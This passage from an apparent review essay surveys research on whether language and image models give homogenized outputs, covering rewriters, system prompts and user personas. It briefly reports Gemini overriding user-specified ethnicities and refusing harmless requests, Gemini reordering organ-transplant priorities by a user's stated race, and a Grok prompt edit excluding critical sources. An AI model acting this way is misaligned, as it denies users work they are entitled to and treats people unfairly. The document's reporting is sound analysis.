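Much of *Artificial Hivemind* still holds. The new answers had an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, close to the original figure, so newer models had not fixed the problem. Models favour one idea on some requests, and they repeat themselves more than the differences between ideas would predict. But the evidence doesn't support the two clusters, the use of 0.8 as a sign of shared ideas, or the conclusion that only new training can help. It also leaves open whether models are less varied than people.

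Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, the month after the reanalysis, but didn't mention it. They do concede in their limitations that the split between river and weaver may be too simple, and that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation.

### Compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standardized creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. They found that the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were, and the difference remained after they controlled for how the answers were structured. The comparison with people makes this better evidence of sameness than a similarity score alone, but a creativity test is not much like asking a chatbot to write a toast.

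The comparison also puts the models at a slight disadvantage. People's answers differ partly because their backgrounds differ, so a nurse and a carpenter will think of different uses for a brick. The models all received the same question, with no information about who was asking. In ordinary use, users would explain what they wanted, which would restore some of the missing variety.

Another possible baseline is the text a model learned from. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with coining the term "generative monoculture" for outputs that are much less diverse than the training data available for a task. Some of this loss of diversity is desirable, because the internet contains a lot of abuse and incorrect arithmetic that models shouldn't reproduce.

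Peter and colleagues review research on why models' answers are alike and find that the most consistently identified cause is post-training, the further training that turns a model of raw text into an assistant. An assistant-style prompt can produce some of the same similarity in models without that training. In their own study, they compared base models with post-trained versions from the same eight families. Each model answered each of 64 differently worded questions about the best climate solutions 50 times, and Peter and colleagues sorted the answers into 48 topics to see which gained or lost prominence. Unlike a similarity score, this method identifies what has gone missing. They also found that a model specialized in climate questions could help preserve a broader range of perspectives.

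Post-training might narrow a model's answers through the automated graders that score its attempts. A grader that consistently scores one of several equally good answers highest would train the model to keep giving that one. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, along with judgements of 500 pairs, and found that people often disagreed about which answer was better. The graders' scores matched average human ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. Some of this drop would be expected from any grader, though, because correlations weaken when the answers being compared are nearly equal.

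### Compared with web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared models with a search engine on 155 topics, including free speech, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They asked 27 models about each topic in 200 wordings, had another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of distinct claims per topic, adjusting for how completely each sample covered the claims a system could produce.

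Models working from memory produced an effective 940 claims per topic on average. When they also received passages from web pages (retrieval), the average rose by about 70%, to nearly 1,600. The top 40 Google results contained about 3,110, which is 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most diverse model. Wright and colleagues call this gap a lower bound because their sample of search results was less complete than their samples from the models.

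These figures describe the variety a population could see. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages about K-pop, and if most people click on only the first result or two, they will see less of it. The same applies to the 200 wordings, since a typical user tries only one or two.

Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Large models had around 190 fewer effective claims than medium models, which had around 220 fewer than small models. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize more, which narrows their answers. Another possibility is that smaller models make more mistakes, which also raise the count.

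Retrieval helped some topics more than others. Topics about the United States were among those that gained most, probably because the researchers ran their searches there. Across countries, the gain was larger where the search results were more diverse. Wright and colleagues also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles. For five of the eight countries tested, the models' answers reflected the English article significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse was not true for any country. The questions were in English, so this is weak evidence of what someone asking in Japanese or Arabic would get.

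### Are models becoming more alike?

Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of claims increased over about three years in every model family except Qwen. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, report the opposite trend for creative answers. They tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026, using the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and a classic psychological test that asks for unusual uses of ten objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. They compared only models from different providers that came out around the same time.

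The average distance between models (1 minus the cosine) fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest on the test of unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on requests from real users. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each family, and the distance fell every time, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on a few odd models. For the unusual-uses test, they embedded each model's whole list as a single text, so some of the convergence could be in the length or layout of the lists. They leave checks on response length to future work.

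The two findings can both be true, because one is about the range of each model's answers and the other about the differences between models. Suppose that in 2023 one model always compares time to a river or a thief, and another always compares it to a weaver or a candle. By 2026, both choose from all four at random. Each model's range has doubled, but the chance that two users of different models get the same metaphor has risen from zero to one in four. The studies also used different material, and factual claims may well have become more varied while creative answers converged.

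### Opinions and advice

Similar advice about religion or family might be more harmful than similar metaphors. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their values. The questions were those on which countries disagree most. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya came last, at 0.28.

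On most questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average. National averages seldom get close to the end of a scale because they combine people who disagree, and many individuals may share Claude's exact position. Claude's consistency is more unusual. At a temperature of 1, it gave the same answer in all five attempts on 40 of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer, a level of agreement not found in any country's population.

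The survey's instructions could have caused Claude's uniform opinions, since they told it to choose the option that best represented its view. Pourdavood repeated the questions with no system prompt, and Claude refused more often but expressed the same values when it answered. So at least in this test, the uniform opinions came from the model.

Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do after their 19-year-old son comes out as gay. He sent each request once with no location and once for each of 12 countries, adding an opening line such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". The location modestly changed how Claude framed its advice, but the effect on the position it took was indistinguishable from zero for all 12 countries. Another instance of Claude judged the positions, and a person who rated 40 of the answers agreed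 with it closely.

Of these experiments, only this one varied the user as well as the wording, and Claude's positions barely changed from user to user. However, a country is weak evidence of what a person believes. An Egyptian father who writes to a chatbot about his gay son may be looking for a way to support him, and a model that guessed his views from his location would be stereotyping him. A fairer test would have users state their own values. Pourdavood cites Tao and colleagues (2024), who told GPT models to answer survey questions as a person from a particular country. This brought the answers closer to the country's real ones for 71% to 81% of countries, although large gaps remained. The study used different models and a much blunter instruction, but it suggests that a model's usual opinions can be a default that users can change if they know to ask.

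## Do shared rewriters make text and images more alike?

Rewriters that polish people's writing usually make it less varied. The evidence on rewriters that expand requests is more mixed, largely because a rewriter can add the same details to every request or different details to each. Most experiments on expanding requests use image generators, since a short description of a picture leaves many details unspecified.

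### Polishing what people wrote

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts in three studies. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 stories from a creative-writing forum on Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. The 12 instructions resembled what a "polish" button might send, such as requests to rephrase the text, correct its grammar, shorten it or make it more formal. Every text got the same instruction, as it would with a shared rewriter.

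Sourati and colleagues gave each text a complexity score, which averaged five features:

- the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same
- the entropy of the vocabulary
- the share of words that are distinct
- the number of words that appear only once
- the average distance between grammatically linked words

They then compared the variance of these scores before and after rewriting. The variance is high if some people write in short, plain sentences and others write in long, elaborate ones. The table gives the change for two of the instructions, calculated from the rounded variances.

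| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3, improve grammar | +23% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues give the reduction in variance as 21% to 50%, though one of the significant reductions is only 18%. In one case the variance rose. The same model, working on the same abstracts, cut the variance by 29% when told to rephrase them but raised it by 23% when told to improve their grammar. The rise narrowly missed significance on their main test, but it is probably real, because a second method gave an interval that did not include zero change. So whether a rewriter reduces the variety in people's writing may depend on which instruction the operator chooses.

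The rewriting mostly kept the content. In 87% of cases, the embedding similarity between the original and the rewritten text was above 0.95, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the research. Texts on the same subject tend to score highly anyway, but four of the researchers also read 20 pairs and rated nearly all as differing only in minor details. The style could still change a lot. In one story, a narrator strapped to a chair can still twist a little from side to side, which a request for academic style turned into "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

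A fall in the variance of complexity shows only that the texts' complexity scores have become more alike. Two wedding toasts can have the same score and no jokes in common, so the score doesn't measure whether polishing has made their jokes more similar. Several of the features also depend on a text's length, so some of the fall could come from rewrites being more uniform in length.

The experiment also had no human editor for comparison. A newspaper's copy desk probably reduces variance too, and most writers don't regard that as a loss. No writer had the chance to reject changes, so the figures apply to people who accept every change. Someone polishing their own toast might accept the corrected spelling but restore a pun.

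### Can readers still tell who wrote it?

Losing differences in complexity would matter less if they were accidental, like typos, so Sourati and colleagues also tested whether polishing removes signs of who the writer is. Their test is some of the best available evidence on user-specific variation. They used speeches by 710 members of Congress, essays by 2,348 students, Facebook posts by 2,691 people, and responses to news articles by 57 people. The writers' traits were known from public records or questionnaires. The researchers trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then ran the same classifiers on polished versions.

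The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing disappeared.

| Trait | Original text | Polished text | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
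| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Sourati and colleagues put the average drop at about six percentage points. That is a large share of what the classifiers could detect, because they weren't much better than guessing to begin with.

However, this probably overstates how much information about the writer is lost, because the classifiers were trained on unpolished text. If a model replaced every young writer's slang with one phrase and every older writer's idioms with another, the polished texts would still reveal age, but a classifier trained on the originals wouldn't have learned to link those phrases to age. Training new classifiers on the polished texts would give a fairer estimate.

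Polishing also made classifiers more likely to label the writers as older, male, Democratic and morally concerned, and as less empathetic and less extraverted. The shift towards Democrats was especially large, and affected speeches by Republicans. Such a shift isn't homogenization by itself, but it means writers who already sound like the model lose the least. The figures for age, gender and party come from speeches in Congress going back to the 1870s, so they may not apply to emails or toasts.

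In their third study, Sourati and colleagues examined particular kinds of words. Women in the original texts used more negative-emotion words than men, but the difference was no longer significant after polishing. Friend-related words also no longer significantly predicted loyalty, and pronouns no longer significantly predicted extraversion. Some of these changes are tiny. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it non-significant. Stronger correlations remained, such as the one between neuroticism and negative-emotion words, which was 0.190 before polishing and 0.199 after. The word counts are therefore weaker evidence of lost identity than the classifier results.

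### The trend since ChatGPT

Most of the 880,000 texts come from a separate study of how writing changed over time. Sourati and colleagues collected about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 paper abstracts, beginning in January 2018. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the monthly variance in the texts' complexity fell while their average complexity rose. The researchers also estimated how many texts AI had written, using a detector that looks for unusually predictable wording. On Reddit and in the abstracts, a higher share of AI writing predicted lower variance in later months. Variance also fell in local news, but the share of AI writing didn't predict it.

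This fits the experiment but is much weaker evidence that AI caused the change. The Granger test used here checks whether one series helps forecast another, and two series can pass it because something else drives both. The people who post stories on Reddit and the topics of computer-science papers may both have changed after 2022. In the experiment, the only difference between the two sets of texts was that a model had rewritten one of them.

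Even if AI caused the trend, rewriters may not be responsible. The detector works best on texts that AI wrote almost entirely, so the estimated share of AI writing includes stories that people generated from a one-line prompt. The sameness of those stories could come from the model's default style rather than from polishing.

### Copying a picture through a hidden rewriter

OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, had a hidden rewriter. By default, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the image model received it, usually adding detail. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this rewriting in a randomized experiment.

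In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues showed each of 1,893 participants one of 15 pictures and gave them at least ten attempts to recreate it from a written description. Everyone earned $4, and those in the top fifth earned another $8. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three systems: the older DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its rewriter, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction for GPT-4 not to change the prompt. Participants did not know that a system might rewrite their words. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their embedding similarity to the target, to reduce the effect of any one lucky image.

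With the rewriter largely suppressed, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users. About half of this difference came from the better model, since the DALL-E 2 users' prompts scored 0.0084 higher when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 3. The other half came from the DALL-E 3 users' prompts, which were 24% longer and more often built on the user's previous attempt.

Rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (95% interval 40% to 76%), leaving 0.0069. That was no greater than the 0.0084 that DALL-E 2 users' prompts gained on DALL-E 3 without any adaptation. The rewriter therefore removed about as much as users gained by learning to use DALL-E 3.

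Jahani and colleagues read some of the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. The rewriting may also have made it harder for participants to learn from their own edits. One target picture showed a woman with black gloves. If a participant adds the gloves to their description while the rewriter changes the lighting and the background, they can't tell what their own edit did. The researchers can't separate these two problems because they didn't rerun the same participants' prompts without the rewriter.

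The true effect of rewriting is probably larger than 58%, because the hidden instruction to leave prompts alone only partly worked. GPT-4 still altered 59% of them, though less heavily than usual. But the effect is small in absolute terms. The newer model's whole advantage was 0.19 standard deviations, so the rewriter removed about 0.11 standard deviations.

Copying a picture is also an unusual task that doesn't suit this rewriter. OpenAI designed it to improve image quality, and someone with only a vague idea of what they want may welcome the extra detail. The models are now old, and a current rewriter might follow users' intentions more closely.

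More importantly, the experiment measures fidelity (how closely people got what they wanted), not how much the results differed between people, so it doesn't show whether rewriting made the images more alike. Adding the same sunset to every prompt would have made them more alike, and adding a random object to each would have made them more varied, but either change would have moved them further from their targets. The result does show that a hidden rewriter can weaken the link between users and outputs, which is the loss that the data-processing inequality allows for.

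### One request, many expansions

Other researchers have used rewriters to make images more varied. In *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation*, a Google DeepMind project, Datta, Ku and colleagues (2024) observed that image generators produce similar images when given the same prompt. When they asked for "jack o lantern designs" four times, they got four very similar pictures, even though the request leaves the style, setting and lighting open. Their rewriter turns the request into a different prompt for each image. One prompt described a lantern-headed figure at a campfire, and another described a giant face built into a glowing pyramid.

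The researchers built the training data backwards, starting with 120,000 attractive images. They used models to write a detailed prompt for each image, then shortened those prompts to resemble what a user might type. They trained a small language model to expand the short prompts into the long ones. In a further round of training, they kept only the expansions that the image generator could turn into good pictures.

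On 700 test requests, the best version of the rewriter raised the variance of the image embeddings by 28%, from 0.0058 to 0.0075. The increase was small compared with the uncertainty around each figure, but it appeared for every version of the rewriter and every type of request. The images matched the original requests slightly less well by an automatic measure, although human raters comparing single images saw no difference in 70% of cases and were evenly split in the rest. The raters judged appeal and accuracy but not variety, so the evidence on variety comes from the embeddings alone. *POET* (2025), a rewriter that adapts its expansions to the individual user, handles the same trade-off between variety and matching the request by rewarding both diversity and similarity to the original prompt.

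In *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2026) wrote increasingly detailed captions for the same sets of photographs and generated images from each caption. More detailed captions produced less varied images in all the models they tested. The decline levelled off with very long captions, at about 30 words for most models, perhaps because the models could no longer follow every instruction. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports a similar decline in other recent image models, including Qwen-Image and CogView4.

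But Zhang and colleagues also found that expanding short captions increased variety, even though it adds detail. For the shortest captions, the generated images were even more varied than real photographs that matched the caption, though the generated images followed the caption less closely. The two findings are consistent because the rewriter wrote a different expansion for each image. Each expansion narrowed the possibilities for one image, but the expansions differed enough from one another to increase variety overall.

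A small simulation in the same paper suggests why image generators need this help. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on four kinds of data point, labelled white dog, black dog, white cat and black cat, and then prompted it with only "cat". Good output would reflect the proportions of white and black cats, which this kind of model doesn't learn. Instead, it produced points between the white and black cats, where the training data had almost none. At a common setting that makes models follow prompts more strictly, the effective number of distinct outputs was 1.03, compared with 1.82 in the real data.

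A language model can supply the missing proportions by choosing "white cat" for some images and "black cat" for others, but the proportions will then reflect the model's own tendencies. If it compares time to a river in four out of five answers, as many models do, a rewriter built on it will probably put a river in most pictures of time, whoever the user is.

### Same details or different details

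Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a rewriter's effect on how much images vary depends on whether it expands identical requests in the same way. If a thousand people ask for "a garden" and the rewriter gives them all the same 30-word description of a cottage garden in June, the images should vary less than they would have without the rewriter, whereas a thousand different descriptions should make them vary more.

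The effect of added detail also depends on who adds it. When a user asks for a Japanese garden in the rain, her results vary less, as she wants, and differ more from other people's. If a shared rewriter adds the rain instead, her results narrow by the same amount, but the rewriter also adds rain for other users, including those who wanted sunshine, so their results become more alike.

More varied output doesn't necessarily give users what they want, as the earlier example of a rewriter that picks one of four tones at random showed. Letting users choose between several versions would help, for example if the four tones are equally popular and each user wants one of them but doesn't mention it in the request.

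| What the rewriter does | Spread of tones | Information about the user | Users who get their tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same tone every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| Adds a random tone | 2 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| Makes four random versions, and the user picks | 2 bits | 0.6 bits | 68% |
| Makes one version in each tone, and the user picks | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

The bottom three rewriters produce the same spread but differ greatly in how well they serve people. The user's choice adds new information, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits the result to what was in the request.

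Datta and colleagues have some evidence that choice helps. Images made with their rewriter beat images from unexpanded requests more often when a rater first picked the best of four from each set. But a different rater made the final comparison, so the result shows that the chosen images had wider appeal, not that they suited the person who chose them.

The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Datta and Zhang and their colleagues measured the variety of images generated from a single request, where everyone who sends that request draws from the same pool of expanded prompts. Jahani and colleagues measured whether people got the image they wanted. DALL-E 3's rewriter could have increased the variety of images for each request while making it harder for each user to get the image they wanted.

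### When Google added variety centrally

Google ran into this problem with Gemini. In early February 2024 it launched a feature in the Gemini app that could generate images of people, and it suspended that ability within about three weeks. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. He wrote that users who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may well want to see such a range, especially as Gemini's users live all over the world.

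But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan said Gemini should follow requests exactly when they specify details such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog", or people in particular historical settings. Some of the images were historically inaccurate, and he called some offensive. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

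Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning was in a rewriter, a system prompt or the model's training, but the effect on users was much the same. The tuning made the default output more varied when a request left ethnicity open, which did little harm to anyone. It also replaced ethnicities that users had specified with random ones. If one person asks for a Black teacher and another for a white veterinarian, and the system varies the ethnicity in both, the two images together may look as diverse as before, but neither person can count on getting what they asked for.

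The narrow defaults that Google had wanted to avoid remained two years later. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic". The analysis classified the people in more than 96% of each model's images as white. Gemini produced mostly women and GPT mostly men, so a user who switched between them would have seen more variety in gender but hardly any in ethnicity. Balestrio used the companies' developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may behave differently if they add instructions.

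### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned users to a shared rewriter and measured how much their results differed from one another. The text studies come closest to measuring differences between people, but they involved no users. Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned users but measured fidelity instead.

Their design would need few changes to test whether the rewriter makes users' results more alike. Participants were trying to recreate 15 different pictures, so the researchers knew what each person wanted, and the researchers generated ten images for every prompt. If the rewriter does make results more alike, images from people with different targets should be more similar when it is on. Comparing these with images from the same person's prompt would show how much of the remaining variation is random. Another group could receive several different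 expansions and choose between them.

The main practical obstacle is turning the rewriter off. An outside researcher may only be able to instruct it not to rewrite prompts, as Jahani and colleagues did. A company that runs its own rewriter could turn it off for a random sample of users. It would then have to find out what those users wanted, perhaps by asking them before they typed their requests.

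## Do shared system prompts narrow the answers and viewpoints users receive?

A system prompt can change a model's answers a great deal, but there is little direct evidence that the prompts companies use make answers less varied. Researchers have found that answers become less varied with inputs that resemble a system prompt, such as the markers around a chat message or a request for a certain output format. The best-documented edits to a real prompt, those to xAI's chatbot Grok, mostly shifted answers in one direction, which is different from reducing their variety.

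### What system prompts contain

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, the largest study of what system prompts contain, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 prompts from 62 vendors. They took the prompts from four public collections in June and July 2026. Users had extracted or reconstructed most of them, so some may be incomplete or altered. Only 31 were official, all from Anthropic.

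A simple program sorted each paragraph by its function. About 58% of the words covered tools and procedures, such as how to run a search or edit a file. Formatting and style took up 12.4%, safety policy 5.4%, and the assistant's identity or persona 2.9%. Emphatic rules ("NEVER", "CRITICAL") dealt with tools about eleven times as often as with harmful content. These figures are rough, since the program correctly sorted only 73% of a test sample of 48 paragraphs.

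Most of this text would not affect a wedding toast. The lines about style and persona, around 15% of the total, are more likely to affect one. But length is a poor guide to influence, because a single sentence can change every answer.

Published prompts give a misleading picture of how much of a system prompt is spent on each topic. For five Anthropic models, Patsakis and colleagues could compare the official prompt with a leaked one. The official prompts averaged 3,080 words, of which 34.5% concerned safety. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with 8.9% on safety, and most of the extra text was about tools.

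If several companies used the same prompt, people who switched products would stay under the same layer. Patsakis and colleagues looked for this in 95 representative prompts by counting shared sequences of five words. Heavy copying was limited to a few pairs:

- RooCode, a coding assistant, shared 54% of its sequences with Cline, which is unsurprising because RooCode is an open-source offshoot of Cline.
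- Tencent's CodeBuddy shared 50% with Cline.
- Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and Perplexity's browser assistant had an overlap of 40%, though the text can't show whether either company borrowed from the other.

Other prompts had similar meanings but different wording. The prompts for Meta AI and ChatGPT-5.5 shared almost no text but had an embedding similarity of 0.87, probably in part because of their shared subject matter.

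Prompts also tend to grow. Anthropic's official prompts for its Sonnet models gained an average of 362 words per release, and those for its larger Opus models gained 585. Leaked Claude prompts appear to grow by nearly 2,900 words from one leak to the next, but some of that growth may only reflect more complete leaks. As instructions accumulate, some may conflict. Of the 407 prompts, 286 included instructions to be both brief and thorough, though perhaps in different situations. Patsakis and colleagues studied only the prompts' text and did not test how it affects answers.

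### How far a prompt shapes the output

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints* to help companies detect, from a rival's outputs alone, whether the rival had stolen their system prompt. For each of eight standard benchmarks, they wrote an original system prompt, a paraphrase of it, and a prompt for a different task in the same field. Four models answered 250 questions per benchmark, three times under each prompt.

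Within a benchmark, the choice of prompt explained an average of 24.4% of the variance in how similar the outputs were. The figure was only 1.7% for MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) but 42.9% for GSM8K (school maths problems). This makes sense because an exam question has the same correct answer under any prompt, while a worked solution can take many forms. The average excludes a benchmark on legal contracts because a loading error had replaced its questions with unrelated ones.

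These percentages depend heavily on the three prompts. One was a paraphrase, which should have little effect, and one was for a different task, which should have a large effect. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much two ordinary chatbot prompts would differ in effect.

A system prompt can have a large effect on answers without narrowing them. Suppose toasts are scored from solemn to funny, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One app's prompt moves its average to −1, another's moves its average to +1, and the variance within each app stays at 1. If the apps are equally popular, the choice of prompt explains half of the total variance. But the toasts within each app vary as much as before, and the toasts from both apps together vary more.

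Suppose instead that both prompts leave the average at 0 and cut the variance by nine-tenths, to 0.1. The choice of prompt explains none of the remaining variance, so comparing the two prompts would not reveal the narrowing. To detect it, a researcher again needs a baseline without either prompt.

### An assistant's opening words

Three studies have made comparisons of this kind, but none of them used a deployed system prompt.

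In *Is Convergence Inevitable*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had three base models, which lack post-training, complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is..." 100 times each. They did the same for nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The completions were fairly varied. For example, Llama 3.1 compared time to a rubber band and a worm.

They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. The most common comparison was less frequent for the other topics. It made up about a third of each model's answers for hope and 16% to 31% for nostalgia. Averaged over the topics, this version gave the most uniform answers in all three models.

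The added words resemble the start of an assistant's reply, not a system prompt. A system prompt that begins "You are a helpful assistant" might have a similar effect on a base model. It would probably have less effect on a commercial chatbot, which already behaves like an assistant.

"Sure! Happy to help." doesn't mention rivers or thieves, so the preference must have been in the models already. Fortier and colleagues tested how easily training could change such preferences by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples. When the training data included one metaphor that used a topic's existing favourite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers, depending on the topic. When it included one that compared time to a sandwich, the model still favoured the river. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it.

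Examples in the prompt could change the answers more easily. When Fortier and colleagues put nature-themed metaphors before the sentence, the models' comparisons shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. Well-known metaphors could make the answers more alike, while unusual ones made them moderately more varied. A company that puts sample answers in its system prompt may therefore affect how varied its model's answers are without intending to.

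### The markers around a chat message

Chat software wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared prompts containing the full set of markers with the bare instruction. They tested five small chat models on nine tasks, including answering everyday questions, finishing stories and recommending books.

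Answers to the bare instruction, without the markers, were more varied in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The difference was especially large for a set of short everyday stories, where the embedding distance between two endings for the same story averaged 0.43 without the markers and 0.25 with them across the five models. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with just the words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety.

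Yun and colleagues also kept the markers and told a model to be creative. Its travel recommendations became even more varied than with the bare instruction, its stories changed only slightly in variety, and its book recommendations became less varied than before.

Some of the extra variety without markers may come from worse answers, since a model is less reliable outside the format it trained on and mistakes can make answers differ. One model that had learned to follow instructions with the markers solved 39% of GSM8K problems with them and 24% without them. An automated grader also preferred the answers it gave with markers.

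Editing a system prompt leaves these markers in place, so the study doesn't measure the effect of the operator's own text. It does help explain the similarity researchers find when they query chat models directly, since those queries normally include the markers too.

### Asking for a particular format

Instructions about output formats are closer to what real system prompts contain. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave the models 31 requests such as "Name a tree", four times each. One version of the request asked for a single word, and another asked for the word in JSON, a format that software can read easily.

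The models' answers became more alike when they had to use JSON. Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were, given the answers of the other models, and the average across all 31 requests fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. That is roughly the difference between an answer that 29% of the others give and one that 33% give. The change was unusually large for the request "Pick a word". The share of the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

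XML, another format that models often use to operate tools, had about the same effect as JSON. YAML and CSV, which models more often read than write, had no significant effect. Asking for the answer in square brackets increased the variety of answers by 0.13 bits. Parikh suspects that training models to use tools also teaches them to give conventional answers in the formats that tools require.

Most of the narrowing was between models rather than within each one. The number of different answers a model gave, as a share of its attempts, fell only from 0.42 to 0.39, but the models' preferred answers did change. In 20 attempts at naming a colour, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean in ordinary chat and always chose it in JSON. Someone who used only one product would see about as much variety as before, but people who used different products would get the same answer more often.

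Parikh used no system prompt and put the format instruction in the user's message. People chatting with an assistant rarely want JSON. The result is more relevant to software that gets a recommendation from a model and shows it to a user, because the user may never learn that the request specified a format.

### Instructions that make answers more varied

A company could also use its system prompt to widen the range of answers. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested an instruction to produce more diverse maths problems and feedback on essays. The instruction lowered average embedding similarity by 28.0% in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and by 11.7% in a group of open-weight models.

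The gains were mostly superficial. The maths problems contained a wider variety of numbers, but the mix of problem types hardly changed. Similarly, when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors, the measured spread increased without clearly adding ideas. The details of an answer seem easier to vary than its approach, at least with a general instruction to be diverse.

### Telling the model who the user is

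System prompts can also include information about the user from a profile or earlier conversations. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether this information has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a chronic illness. They then asked for a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups. A separate program scored how negative each description was.

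For each group described, Neumann and colleagues calculated the difference in negativity between the most and least negative descriptions across audiences. For five of the six models, this difference was larger when the user's identity was in the system prompt. The increase was greatest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and there was essentially none for GPT-4o mini.

For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude accused centrists of protecting economic inequality. When it identified the user as a nationalist, Claude wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When users identified themselves in their own messages instead, Claude gave the socialist and the nationalist nearly the same neutral description of centrists.

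So the system prompt made answers differ more between groups. But the answers depend on the group label, so a socialist who admires centrists would get the same hostile description as one who despises them.

The comparison also has a serious weakness. The system prompt identified the user and told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", but that instruction was missing when the identity was in the user's message. The instruction might account for much of the difference, so the experiment can't show that the identity's position matters on its own.

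In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios. In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped its second- and third-ranked patients when the system prompt, rather than the user's message, identified the user as Black. When the information was in the system prompt, it also answered in an imitation of Black American speech. The user's ethnicity has no bearing on which patient should get an organ, so this variation is not worth preserving.

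### What happened when xAI edited Grok's prompt

Grok's prompt changed repeatedly in 2025, and users noticed the effects of several changes within days or even hours. In February, the prompt gained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). xAI removed the instruction after users found it. An instruction like this narrows viewpoints directly, because it excludes a set of sources from everyone's answers on the subject.

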